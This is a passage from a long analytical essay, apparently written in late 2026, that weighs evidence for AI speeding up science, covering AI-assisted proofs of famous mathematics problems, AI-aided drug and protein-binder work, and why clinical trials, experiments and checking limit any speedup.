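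That is at most 880,000 hours of agent time, or about a century of work, in less than four days. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI estimates the computing cost at several million dollars. We can't tell how much the number of agents mattered, so this doesn't refute Naam's doubts about swarms. OpenAI's account includes no comparison with a smaller group given the same hints, and OpenAI switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model along the way.

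Lean checks the formal proof, not necessarily the written one. According to a summary by Torres (2026), Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen show that the two don't correspond in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The theorem is proved either way, but readers of the written argument can't assume that a computer has checked it.

In November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, also using AI heavily, proved that a singularity can form without any outside force. Tao (2026) says in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that they followed one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work. They first computed an approximate solution that repeats at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it.

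### Yang–Mills theory

Yang–Mills theory describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, which holds atomic nuclei together. Physicists calculate with it by approximation, for instance by replacing space and time with a grid of points. Solving the Millennium problem requires a proof that an exact theory exists, which the approximations approach as the grid gets finer. It also requires a proof that this theory has a "mass gap", meaning that its lightest particle has a mass above zero.

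On 26 October OpenAI announced a computer-checked proof of the existence half of the Yang–Mills problem, for the "pure" theory, which leaves out matter such as quarks. It gave the proof to a committee of five outside experts, chaired by the physicist David Gross. The committee held the proof back from publication while checking it, and accepted it in November. Its statement, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026), says that a computer can settle whether a formal proof is valid. The hard question was whether OpenAI had proved the theorem it announced. OpenAI's first formal theorem was slightly too weak to establish that the theory in the proof was Yang–Mills theory. The committee wrote stronger tests, and the proof passed them.

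The committee also complains that OpenAI didn't properly credit the earlier work the proof relies on. This is partly a question of fairness, but it also matters for Smith's argument, because the proof is weaker evidence of what agents can do by themselves if people had already done most of the work. Poor credit could also discourage mathematicians from laying the groundwork for the next such proof, since their careers depend on getting credit.

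### The Riemann hypothesis and invariant subspaces

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, is that all the points where a certain function equals zero lie on a single line, apart from some that are easy to describe. Mathematicians care because the positions of these points determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates that there are 78,628 primes below a million, and the true number is 78,498. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's error for primes below a million can be no more than about 550, and similar limits apply for numbers too large for anyone ever to count the primes below them.

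In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had failed to prove the hypothesis but had raised the proven lower bound on the share of these points that lie on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. Alpöge released a complete proof on 20 November.

Alpöge worked with Claude for months. He suggested combining two methods that had succeeded in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a case where the combination might also work. Claude then found many of the decisive steps, and according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026), Alpöge acknowledges that it surpassed him towards the end.

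The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it as correct on all four of Buzzard's points. Experts had already vetted the statement, because it belongs to Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independently written checkers also accepted the proof. Two of these checkers come with a proof, based on ordinary set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

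By 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, had rewritten the proof in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that six checkers accepted the short version. Understanding the proof is taking longer. Rubinstein's draft guide is 265 pages, and its central step still depends on 13 statements that the guide doesn't fully prove.

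On 2 December Anthropic posted a solution to the invariant subspace problem. If you rotate ordinary space about a vertical axis, vertical arrows stay vertical and horizontal arrows stay horizontal. Each of these sets is called an invariant subspace because the rotation never moves an arrow out of it. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every reasonably well-behaved operation on Hilbert space, the infinite-dimensional kind of space used in quantum mechanics, has an invariant subspace other than the two trivial ones, which are zero alone and the entire space.

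*Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), on the site Matemáticas y sus fronteras, reports that a five-page paper signed by Claude answers the problem in the negative by constructing a counterexample. An internal model found the argument, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed the proof checkers. Apart from posing the question and developing the theory around it, people seem to have contributed less to this result than to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The paper also shows that AI proofs of famous results can be short.

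### What remains unsolved

Several Millennium problems were still open in late November, Yam News reported. They include the mass gap and P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. The Hodge conjecture and the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture are also open, though OpenAI has published partial results on both.

Progress on elliptic curves has been more modest. These are equations such as y² = x³ − 2x + 1, and a curve's rank is roughly the number of independent solutions in fractions needed to generate all the others. Between August and November, AI-assisted searches raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But Quanta's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) explains that the searches relied on a technique the mathematician Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006. Nobody yet knows whether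 ranks have an upper limit.

The pace of autumn 2026 may also be hard to sustain, because it draws on a stock of good problems that mathematicians spent decades building up. Better models will solve more of the 3,628 that OpenAI's model didn't, but eventually someone will have to pose new ones worth solving. On 3 September, a few days before OpenAI's announcement, Tao (2026) worried that a mostly AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem could contaminate it as a source of further advances. People often develop new methods while trying to solve a famous problem, and an unreadable solution takes away the challenge without providing those methods.

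A week later, Tao (2026) and 24 other Fields Medalists declared in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that AI companies harm mathematics by using its problems as benchmarks. The economist Tyler Cowen (2026) is more hopeful. In *The mathematicians rebel against AI*, he expects AI to bring enormous benefits to economics, most of which economists can't yet foresee. The same could well be true of mathematics. So far, research on singularities has continued. Within 11 weeks of OpenAI's announcement, Alpöge, Buckmaster and Matei Coiculescu had also written a readable proof for frictionless fluids with no outside force.

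### The case for more mathematicians

In September, Tao's blog published *We're gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, a guest post by the computer scientist Amit Sahai (2026), who expects AI to increase the need for mathematicians. Sahai remembers fellow students who gave up on research because they took longer than the best students to understand new ideas. He writes that every mathematician will now learn how it feels to be unable to keep up. If so, being slower than someone else is no longer much of a reason to leave, and AI is producing plenty of proofs that people have yet to understand. Loh (2026), in *Why Do We Need Human Mathematicians Anymore?*, goes further, predicting a shortage of people in every industry.

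Cohn (2026) explains in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics* that having the answers isn't enough, because someone who lacks the relevant understanding can't work out which question to ask. Mathematics that nobody understands is therefore also less useful. The UK's Academy for the Mathematical Sciences similarly expects human experts to remain essential for choosing questions and putting discoveries to use, in a report quoted by Tao (2026) in *The mathematical sciences in an AI-enabled world*.

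One objection is that AI can also explain the proofs. Claude helped shorten the Riemann proof within five days, and Rubinstein wrote his guide with help from three companies' models. People would still have to read the explanations to understand the proofs, but that doesn't mean universities should hire more people.

Recruits may also be hard to find. Ranade (2026), in *AI, Mathematics, Education, and a public goods problem*, describes a student who used to be very motivated but no longer feels like making an effort, because the models "can do everything with just a prompt". Even if Sahai is right that mathematics could use many more people, fewer may apply.

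### How far mathematics predicts other fields

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel thinks what happened to mathematics will happen to AI research next. Earlier in 2026, he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (November 2026), he says he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. The speed of progress in mathematics was a major reason he changed his forecast.

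It makes sense to expect AI research to speed up next, because it also takes place on computers and a program can score a new training method automatically. But a better score is much weaker evidence than a proof, because the method may only have made the model better at that test. Experiments also need a lot of computing power and can take weeks, whereas OpenAI's mathematical results took hours. In October, OpenAI's agents still failed to complete most four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. Patel could be right about what will happen but expect it several years too early.

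Mathematics gives less support to Smith's prediction for every field by 2030. Mathematical problems usually have precise statements, and the literature contains complete arguments that a model can learn from. Biologists and economists work with vaguer questions and need evidence they can't collect by thinking.

AI mathematics could also help other sciences directly, and Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) suggests it could speed up discoveries in medicine and engineering. The most famous results are poor examples, though. Tao pointed out that settling the Navier–Stokes question wouldn't radically change how anyone models the weather or the climate, because people already know from experience how well their simulations work. Scientists may gain more from ordinary mathematical help, such as a faster way to do a calculation they need every week.

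The low success rate would also be a much bigger problem in other fields. At one success in 11, researchers pay for 11 attempts to get one result. That result costs $2,200 if each attempt uses $200 of computing, but $11 million if each attempt needs a $1 million experiment.

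## Results in medicine, biology and physics

Outside mathematics, scientists usually have to run an experiment to find out whether an idea is right. Smith's examples from medicine, biology and physics come from a lecture by Jack Clark and from announcements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They range from a half-hour computer analysis to an antibody that made sick mice stronger, so some support his forecast much more strongly than others.

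### Clark's evidence for a speedup

Smith relies on Clark for the claim that science has been accelerating for two years. Clark gave a lecture on 17 October at the annual meetings of the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank in Bangkok. In the text of the lecture, published in his newsletter as *Import AI 477*, Clark (2026) goes further and says that the singularity has begun. He means a time when AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up.

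Smith describes his evidence cautiously, as "first signs" and "evocative examples". In biology, researchers have used AI to design viruses from scratch and to find drug candidates, and some largely AI-designed drugs are already in trials. In robotics, AI systems can increasingly operate laboratory equipment by themselves. His mathematical examples include the Navier–Stokes problem.

These examples show that AI can contribute to research, but not that research as a whole has sped up. Every year brings some impressive discoveries, so detecting a speedup requires counting the same kind of result in the same way before and after AI arrived. Bloom and colleagues did something similar for new drugs by comparing approvals with research spending, but their figures end in 2014.

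Clark's one comparison over time is that Anthropic's researchers now produce almost ten times as much code as they did in the company's first four years. But more code doesn't necessarily mean more discoveries, just as OpenAI's much heavier use of agents brought only a modest rise in experiments. EconoTimes' report on the lecture, *Anthropic's Clark Urges Governments to Prepare for AI-Driven Science* (2026), mentions a physics preprint in which GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of 50 problems. That is an excellent score, but a single test can't show how the pace of discovery in physics has changed.

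The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) reports in *从记者到千亿富豪，“最牛文科生”赌中奇点* that Clark also told his audience there might be a billion virtual researchers, compared with today's roughly ten million researchers. If the virtual researchers were as good as people, the number of effective researchers would rise about 100-fold. With a β of 3.4, technology would eventually become 3.9 times better than otherwise if no work is duplicated, or 1.6 times better if λ is a third.

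Clark isn't a neutral source. Forbes estimated his fortune at $15.5 billion in September, and he acknowledges that he both describes AI's progress and contributes to it.

### Anthropic's drug collaborations

On 27 October Anthropic published *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), about its work with the large drug company Bristol Myers Squibb, the investment firm The Column Group and four biotechnology companies. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 (2026) describes each project in *アンソロピック、Claudeによる創薬研究の途中経過を公表*. Anthropic thinks delays occur throughout drug development, so the partners tried Claude on many tasks besides designing molecules.

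The 70% figure in Smith's essay concerns CAR-T cell therapy, a cancer treatment. Doctors take T cells, a type of immune cell, from a patient, add a gene for an artificial receptor, and put the cells back. The receptor's outer end binds to a target on cancer cells, and its signalling domain, inside the T cell, triggers the attack. Six researchers at Generate Biomedicines used Claude Code to redesign part of this gene, and one design was about 70% shorter than the standard version. Generate wants shorter designs because they leave room for other genetic instructions that adapt the cells to different cancers.

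The shorter design also seems to work. In laboratory tests, immune cells that carried it made about ten times as many receptors, killed tumour cells more efficiently and stayed active for longer.

CAR-T therapy has produced lasting remissions in blood cancers, as Sun (2026) describes in *The tumor targetome in CAR-T and TCR-T cell therapy*. Generate is aiming at solid tumours, which are much harder to treat for reasons Mendoza (2026) explains in *Overcoming barriers to CAR T cell therapy in solid tumors through cytokine engineering*. The cells of a tumour don't all carry the same target, and some escape by mutating. Physical barriers keep T cells out, and the tumour's surroundings suppress and exhaust those that get in. Killing tumour cells in a laboratory involves few of these difficulties, so nobody knows yet whether the new design would help patients.

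The claim of binding more than ten times tighter comes from BigHat Biosciences, which improved two antibody fragments, one that targets cancer cells and one that keeps a drug in the body longer. Claude had access to BigHat's system for managing experimental data and proposed changes to the fragments, and the company's laboratory made and tested about 1,010 variants in about ten weeks. When a standard measure of stability began to look misleading, Claude and the researchers went back to the raw data and proposed a different measure and a change to the test.

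The best variants bound more than ten times as tightly as the molecules BigHat started with. Chemists measure binding by K, the concentration of a drug that occupies half of its targets, and a lower K means tighter binding. At a concentration C, the drug occupies this share of its targets:

share occupied = C / (C + K)

If K falls from 10 units to 1, a drug at a concentration of 1 occupies 50% of its targets instead of 9%. At a concentration of 100, the share rises only from 91% to 99%. So tighter binding can allow a much lower dose, but it adds little if the dose was already high enough. The fragments also became easier to handle. One stayed dissolved at temperatures 18 degrees higher, and the other clumped less than a hundredth as fast. BigHat compared the fragments with its own starting molecules, so the results don't show whether human experts would have done as well in the same ten weeks.

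The 89% saving is in time spent reviewing paperwork. Before testing a drug on patients, a company has to document how its manufacturer made each batch and show that the batch met strict quality standards. Enveda's manufacturing chemists spent up to three-quarters of their working time on documents. According to Health Data Management's *Enveda urges drug developers to reuse its AI manufacturing-record checker* (2026), the company tested Claude on 1,061 pages of records for a drug in mid-stage trials. Four reviewers took almost 26 hours. In one timed run with Claude, the review took just under three hours, including the time people spent judging what it had flagged.

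Claude found all 11 problems that people had found, plus 7 more that Enveda considered relevant and resolved with the manufacturer. It misread a handwritten note but marked it for checking. People and Claude reviewed the same material, so the comparison is direct, but it covers only one set of records. People have to judge every problem Claude flags, so it would save less time on records that produced more false alarms.

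Enveda also had Claude draft regulatory documents, one of which took 4 hours instead of about 3 months. Reviewers corrected a unit-conversion error in a draft guide to the drug for doctors running a trial before sending the guide to the US regulator. Such errors can be dangerous, since confusing milligrams with micrograms changes a dose by a factor of 1,000.

The other two partners have reported less. The Column Group is setting up a company, Pleiades, that will use Claude to run many drug programmes with a small staff. Its first tool assesses whether a possible drug target is worth pursuing, and the firm has tried it on 45 pairs of targets and diseases. Bristol Myers Squibb has used Claude to assess the trial plan for an early-stage drug and estimate the chance of success. A senior executive there says a single prompt produced a solid first analysis that would normally take days. The accuracy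 of the estimate is much harder to establish, because a forecast of 30% is compatible with both success and failure. The company would have to compare many such forecasts with the results of finished trials.

### Food allergy and muscular dystrophy

Smith mentions Claude's progress towards a food-allergy treatment separately from the six collaborations, but it appears to come from one of them, the Divergence Labs project that produced the 35,000 antibody designs. He may be counting the same work twice.

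In an allergic person, antibodies called immunoglobulin E, or IgE, sit on immune cells and set off a reaction when they meet a food such as peanut. Standard medication neutralizes IgE in the blood. Divergence wants to remove it from the immune cells as well. Its proposed drug is an antibody with two working parts, one that binds IgE tightly and one that pulls it off the cell.

Claude turned this goal into a detailed plan and produced the 35,000 designs in about a month, working almost by itself. According to webindia123's *Anthropic uses Claude to generate 35,000 antibody designs for food allergy treatment* (2026), Divergence identified 3 designs that could bind IgE and 20 that could dislodge it. Three of the 20 appeared to dislodge more IgE than the standard medication. The company now has to combine the two parts into one molecule.

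The 23 working designs, about one in 1,500 of the total, are therefore the real result. The total of 35,000 mostly reflects how easy it has become to generate designs by computer. Making and testing that many would take nearly seven years at the rate BigHat's laboratory worked through its variants.

An antibody that binds its target is also still far from being a drug. In SynBioBeta's *Anthropic Is Hiring Biologists, Building Wet Labs, and Betting Big*, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, whose company develops antibodies, says several companies can now make antibodies that bind tightly to many different targets. He says the next step is to make them stable and easy to manufacture. He thinks progress has been fast but doesn't expect anyone to get a finished drug candidate by "pushing a button" soon.

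Anthropic's work on muscular dystrophy is further along. It bought a one-person company that was developing treatments for two rare forms of the disease. Results have been published for only one, LAMA2-related congenital muscular dystrophy, in which children lack laminin α2, a protein that supports the membrane around muscle fibres. Their muscles make extra laminin α4, a similar protein, but it can't do the same job. The proposed treatment is an antibody that links laminin α4 to a molecule on the surface of the muscle cell.

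In a preliminary test, mice without laminin α2 received either the antibody or a liquid with no drug in it. Mice given one version of the antibody had about twice the maximum muscle force and grip strength of the untreated mice, though they may still have been weaker than healthy mice.

The founder got from the idea to promising mouse results in under 18 months. Claude helped arrange contracts with 11 outside research organizations, handle logistics and coordinate experiments, and it did much of the work of running the company. So it sped up the project largely by doing a manager's work. This fits Smith's argument quite well, because one scientist could do what might otherwise take a small staff. But the project hasn't been compared with a similar one that didn't use AI. Anthropic hopes to begin human trials in late 2028 at the earliest, if the treatment keeps working.

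### Designing proteins

AI companies have also tested whether general-purpose models can design binders, which are proteins that attach to a chosen target. A binder can block a harmful protein or carry a drug to a tumour. In August, Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* reported that Claude had tried to design binders for 15 targets and succeeded with 14. Between 22% and 35% of the individual designs worked. Each target has traditionally taken a specialist weeks or months. *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Claude beat human experts on some targets. It also reports that Claude took minutes to interpret the measurements chemists use to check what a sample contains and how pure it is.

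The exception was maltose-binding protein, whose smooth surface has few places for a binder to attach. Claude's designs also bound only weakly to an artificial protein called BBF-14, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests*. In October, Anthropic turned to the toxins in scorpion venom. Anthropic's *How Claude designed protein binders against scorpion neurotoxins* (2026) describes how a research version of Claude worked from one prompt and four follow-ups, and how two other companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, tested 211 of its designs for binding.

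OpenAI announced similar work on 24 November. Turner's *November 2026 links* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its GPT-6 models can design new proteins using only reasoning and general-purpose coding tools, without specialized biology models. In OpenAI's laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to UA.News' *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (2026), which summarizes a report by the journal Nature.

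For these tests, however, specialized models did help, by supplying some of the amino-acid sequences and helping choose which candidates to test. Choosing candidates this way can greatly raise the success rate. Suppose a general model produces 1,000 designs, of which 10 would bind. If a specialized model keeps 8 of those 10 and 69 of the other 990, about 10% of the remaining designs will bind, compared with 1% of the original set. OpenAI's 11% is therefore the success rate of GPT-6.2 and the specialized models together.

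The results also don't show that Claude is two or three times as good at this as GPT-6.2, because the two companies used different sets of targets, and some proteins are much harder to bind than others. Even 11% is a useful rate, because laboratories can test many designs at once. If each design has an 11% chance of binding, testing 26 gives a 95% chance of at least one success. At 35%, 7 designs are enough.

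### OpenAI on neurodegeneration and Google on physics

Smith writes that OpenAI has announced a possible breakthrough treatment for neurodegenerative disease. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease* seems to describe the same work, which took 32 minutes. If there were 2,000 agents, they did more than 1,000 hours of work in that time, or about half a year of full-time work for one person. An analysis this fast can find a promising treatment in existing data, but it can't include an experiment on living cells, let alone patients, so Smith's qualifier "possible" is important.

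The physics examples come from a 13 October post by Pushmeet Kohli, chief scientist of Google Cloud, who wrote that the Gemini 4 Argon model had contributed to "remarkable advances" by Google DeepMind and its collaborators. Smith says these include breakthroughs in fusion reactor design, rare-disease research and quantum computing. He gives no figures for any of them, and neither does Kohli in the post.

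The missing details matter because a breakthrough in fusion design could mean, for example, that an AI model found a reactor shape that performs better in a simulation, or that it controlled the hot gas in a real reactor for longer than before. The first result would be a good reason to run an experiment, and the second would show that the idea works.

### How far the results have got

The table lists the main results by the furthest stage they have reached. It includes some drugs in human trials that Smith doesn't mention.

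| Furthest stage | Results |
|---|---|
| Design or analysis | OpenAI's study of a Parkinson-like disease; Google's work on fusion, rare diseases and quantum computing |
| Laboratory test passed | Shorter CAR-T instructions; tighter-binding antibody fragments; separate parts of an allergy drug; protein binders from Claude and GPT-6.2 |
| Animal test passed | Antibody for muscular dystrophy |
| Human trial started | Generate's ovarian cancer therapy; three drug candidates from Enveda |
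| Approved use | None |

Google's results are in the first row only because Smith gives no measurements for them, and some may deserve a higher place. The table omits Enveda's document checker because it is a tool for developing drugs.

The ovarian cancer treatment is a CAR-T therapy, but the trial doesn't test the shorter instructions that Generate designed with Claude. Nexithon Technologies' *Generate's GB-5267* (2026) describes the treatment as AI-designed and reports that the first patient received it on 1 October. Generate chose the design for how well the cells kill, multiply and survive, whereas developers have often ranked such therapies by how tightly they bind. Roswell Park (2026), the cancer centre in Buffalo that runs the trial, hopes to overcome some of the barriers that have held back cell therapies in solid tumours. The trial will enroll only 18 people because it is meant to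 test whether the treatment is safe, so it can't reliably show whether the treatment works.

Enveda, which uses AI to search plants and microbes for possible drugs, is testing three candidates in humans for immune diseases and obesity, according to the journalist Gwendolyn Wu's *Enveda, an AI drugmaker, banks $311M in venture funding* (2026). Anthropic's Eric Kauderer-Abrams told Tech Brew (2025) that the first wave of AI-designed drugs was entering early trials and that it was "too early to call it". A year later, none of the results in the table includes evidence that a drug has helped a patient. Most experimental drugs fail in trials, so several of these drugs probably will too.

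A drug's place in the table also doesn't show how much AI sped up its development. The trial in Buffalo could succeed even if AI had saved no time. Enveda's paperwork test, which is on Anthropic's list, is more direct evidence for Smith's claim about faster research than the trial or the mouse experiment, because the company timed both people and AI doing the same job.

Most of these reports come from companies that sell the models, or from their partners. OpenAI released a paid model for the life sciences on 30 October, three days after Anthropic's report. International Business Times' *Anthropic Announced New Achievements in Drug Research and Lab Work* (2026) reports that Anthropic now has its own biology laboratory as well as the muscular dystrophy programme. It could therefore profit from the drugs as well as the models. The measurements may still be correct, and Anthropic did publish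 Claude's failure with maltose-binding protein. But the companies choose which projects to announce. If a company tries 50 projects and describes the best six, every figure can be accurate and readers can still greatly overestimate how often AI helps.

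## Experiments, clinical trials and checking as limits

Extra AI agents can't make cells grow faster or patients recover sooner. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) examines what would still limit science if AI did nearly every computer-based scientific task better, faster and more cheaply than people. The remaining limits include choosing what to test, getting physical evidence, checking results and deciding whom to trust. Smith's forecast depends on how much these limits would slow science.

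### How one slow step limits a project

Suppose a share s of a project's time can't be shortened, and AI does the rest k times as fast. The whole project then speeds up by this factor:

speedup = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/k)

The speedup can't exceed 1/s, however large k becomes. This is Amdahl's law. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) illustrates it with hardware design. If engineers spend a fifth of their time producing a design, doing that part 20 times as fast makes the whole project only 1.235 times as fast, and doing it instantly would make the project only 1.25 times as fast.

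Clinical trials are usually the slowest part of developing a new drug. They take about seven years and cost more than $1 billion per drug, according to *Intelligence is not the main bottleneck* (Teslo, 2026). Demis Hassabis has said that developing one drug takes ten years on average, which would leave about three for preclinical work. With trials taking 70% of the time, even instant preclinical research would speed up development by a factor of only 1.43. If preclinical work takes six years instead of three, the maximum speedup is 1.86.

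Hassabis thinks AI might reduce the ten years to months or even weeks. That could be true of designing a drug, but bringing one to patients would take years unless trials also got much shorter.

The formula describes how long one project takes, though, and doesn't limit how many can run at once. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) contrasts it with Gustafson's law, which describes using extra computing power to solve more problems in the same time. A company with ten times as many good drug candidates could test them side by side and, seven years later, start getting ten times as many drugs, although each would have taken as long as before.

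Smith expects AI agents to help with research, but clinical trials need patients, doctors and money. The US Food and Drug Administration approves roughly 50 new drugs a year. If trials cost $1 billion per drug, the total for 50 drugs is $50 billion, and for 500 it would be $500 billion.

Savings elsewhere could pay for some of this. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025), Benjamin Jones includes budgets in a model of AI's effect on research. He supposes that machines become infinitely good at the tasks they already do, which take about a third of research spending. In the model, these tasks also cause a third of the delay, so removing that delay speeds up research by a factor of 1.5. The laboratory can then spend the freed third of its budget on the remaining tasks, which gives another factor of 1.5 and a total of 2.25. If AI can do only half of the machine tasks,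 because the others need equipment such as microscopes and particle accelerators, the total falls to 1.44.

The limits loosen a lot if AI also takes over work that people do now. If machines did all their tasks infinitely well, research could go 4 times as fast with 25% of human tasks automated, and 225 times as fast with 90% automated. Jones therefore expects potentially enormous gains in pure mathematics and software, and perhaps only modest ones in drug development and particle physics.

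These numbers depend on how much one weak task holds back the others. Jones relies on estimates from hundreds of fields, but they come from differences between the people on research teams, not between machines. Jones also notes that in his own field, economics, his computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economists' understanding of the economy hasn't improved by anything like that much.

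### What scientists report

Codreanu and colleagues' survey of 637 researchers in the United States and Britain suggests that AI is already moving the bottleneck in research toward later stages, such as experiments and data collection. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that about 44% of the researchers said their main bottleneck had shifted this way over the past two years, and 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown.

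The researchers came from online panels, which may include too many frequent users of AI. More than half didn't report a shift. A longer list of hypotheses can also be useful if it lets a laboratory choose a better one. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study didn't examine the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspects many are worth considering.

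Scientists lose part of the time AI saves them to checking its output. Among those who save time, 89% spend more than a tenth of the savings on checking, and 46% spend more than a quarter. Someone who saves seven hours a week and spends a quarter of that on checking gains about five and a quarter hours, or 13% of a 40-hour week, which is useful but much less than a golden age would need.

Scientists in health and the life sciences, who often have to check predictions in the laboratory, reported spending a larger share of their saved time on checking than scientists in any other field. Codreanu expects people to keep doing some of this checking even as models improve, at least in the short and medium term.

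Codreanu and colleagues conclude from the study's Gemini interactions and inventory of specialized models that scientists use general chatbots mostly for analysis, coding and writing, and specialized models for predictions and simulations. *Science at the Frontier*, a similar OpenAI study by Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's use.

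In OpenAI's survey, 98% of respondents expected AI to speed up discovery in their field, most often because it would help them finish research tasks faster. They know their own fields well, but they had all signed up for a ChatGPT plan for researchers. Their main reason is also weaker than it sounds, because reading and writing faster doesn't help much if the next experiment has to wait for a free microscope.

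### Choosing better candidates

AI can ease a testing bottleneck without speeding up any test, by making more of the tests succeed. Agrawal, McHale and Oettl (2026) show how in another paper called *AI in Science*. They treat research as a chain of four stages and multiply the productivity of each:

research productivity = questions × ideas × designs × tests

In their drug example, a team notices that no drug exists for a faulty protein, thinks of a kind of molecule that might work, designs specific candidates and tests them. Productivity in design is the chance that a candidate passes its test, and productivity in testing is the number of tests a scientist can run in a given time. A laboratory that runs 100 tests a year with a 1% success rate finds one working molecule. If AI raises the success rate to 10%, the laboratory finds ten with the same number of tests.

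AI has helped most with design, because there are often too many possible molecules to test and plenty of data to learn from. AlphaFold is the best-known example. Choosing a research question takes more judgement, and there is often less data. Agrawal and colleagues expect that choosing questions will still require people for now, though AI has already gone further in mathematics than they expected in March.

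Their model assumes that a team always has enough people to run its tests. In a laboratory that is already fully booked, more questions and ideas only lengthen the queue, as many of the surveyed scientists report. Agrawal and colleagues also cite evidence that specialist laboratories hired more biologists after AlphaFold appeared, to check and interpret its predictions.

Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) gives an example of how AI might better choose which hypotheses to test. The microbiologist José Penadés and his team had spent most of a decade working out how some superbugs spread antibiotic resistance. Before they published, he described the problem to Co-Scientist, the company's research agent. Within two days it returned five possible explanations, with the team's own ranked first. Starting with that hypothesis would have saved the team years, but only their experiments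 could show that it was correct.

In the other example, Gary Peltz of Stanford University chose two existing drugs that might treat liver scarring, and Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on living human liver cells, neither of Peltz's drugs worked, but two of Co-Scientist's did. This is encouraging, but five drugs are too few to prove much. If the same five drugs had been split between them at random, Co-Scientist would have had both working drugs 30% of the time.

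Large-scale computation can also produce poor candidates. Scientists at Meta and Georgia Tech used 40 million simulations to build a model that screens materials for capturing carbon dioxide from the air. Critics questioned how well the chosen materials would bind the gas, and one wished the team had "computed a bit less and thought a bit more". One of the scientists replied that they had wanted to try out better methods, not to settle on particular materials.

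Teslo's *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* puts the success rate of drugs that enter clinical trials at about 10%. Choosing candidates perfectly could only raise that to 100%, so it would produce at most ten times as many drugs from the same number of trials. The table compares this with other improvements, assuming three years of preclinical work and seven years of trials.

| Improvement | Years to develop a drug | Successes per 100 drugs entering trials |
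|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| Instant preclinical work | 7 | 10 |
| Half of all drugs succeed | 10 | 50 |
| Trials take one year | 4 | 10 |
| All three | 1 | 50 |

Better selection therefore increases the number of new drugs more than faster laboratory work does, but it's also harder. About 10% of drugs that enter trials succeed overall. About 58% of those that reach Phase III, the large final trials, succeed there, so only about 17% get through the earlier phases. If AI prevented every Phase III failure, the overall success rate would rise only to 17%. To raise it much further, AI has to predict what happens when people first take a drug, but developers have trained most models on data from cells and animals.

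### Why clinical trials are slow

Ruxandra Teslo, a geneticist who campaigns for faster clinical trials, argues that regulation and trials limit medicine more than a lack of intelligence does. She compares this to housing in London, where planning rules and local opposition have caused a shortage even though people have known how to build homes for centuries.

In February, Amodei speculated in an interview that trials might take one year once AI designs better drugs. Teslo replies that Amodei confuses a trial's chance of success with its length. Even if a drug is almost certain to work, a company still has to recruit patients, satisfy regulators and wait for the drug's effects to appear.

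Her best example is osteoporosis, a disease that weakens bones. Rats without ovaries lose bone much as women do after menopause, so tests on them predict unusually well which drugs will work. Nearly 84% of Phase III trials for osteoporosis succeed, compared with about 58% across all diseases. Yet only two candidates remain in late-stage development. A trial typically costs $500 million to $1 billion, because the company has to follow 10,000 to 16,000 people for three to five years until enough of them break a bone.

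A more effective drug can be tested with fewer people or in less time. Suppose 4% of patients on the standard treatment break a bone within three years, and a new drug reduces this to 3%. A three-year trial needs about 14,000 people to have a 90% chance of detecting the difference. If the drug instead reduces fractures to 1%, the trial needs about 1,100 people. It could also be done in one year with about 3,500 people, if fractures happen at a steady rate.

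So a much better drug can make a trial smaller and shorter, which supports Amodei. But the short trial would reveal less about safety. If none of the roughly 1,750 people taking the new drug had a particular side effect, doctors could be 95% confident only that it affects fewer than about 1 in 580 patients in the first year, and they would learn nothing about harm that takes five years to appear.

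Teslo thinks regulators could save time by accepting more surrogate endpoints, measurements that predict whether patients will benefit. A scan can show denser bones long before a trial has recorded enough fractures to show whether a drug works. But getting regulators to accept bone density took 12 years, and Teslo blames scattered trial data, weak funding and an opaque process rather than difficult science.

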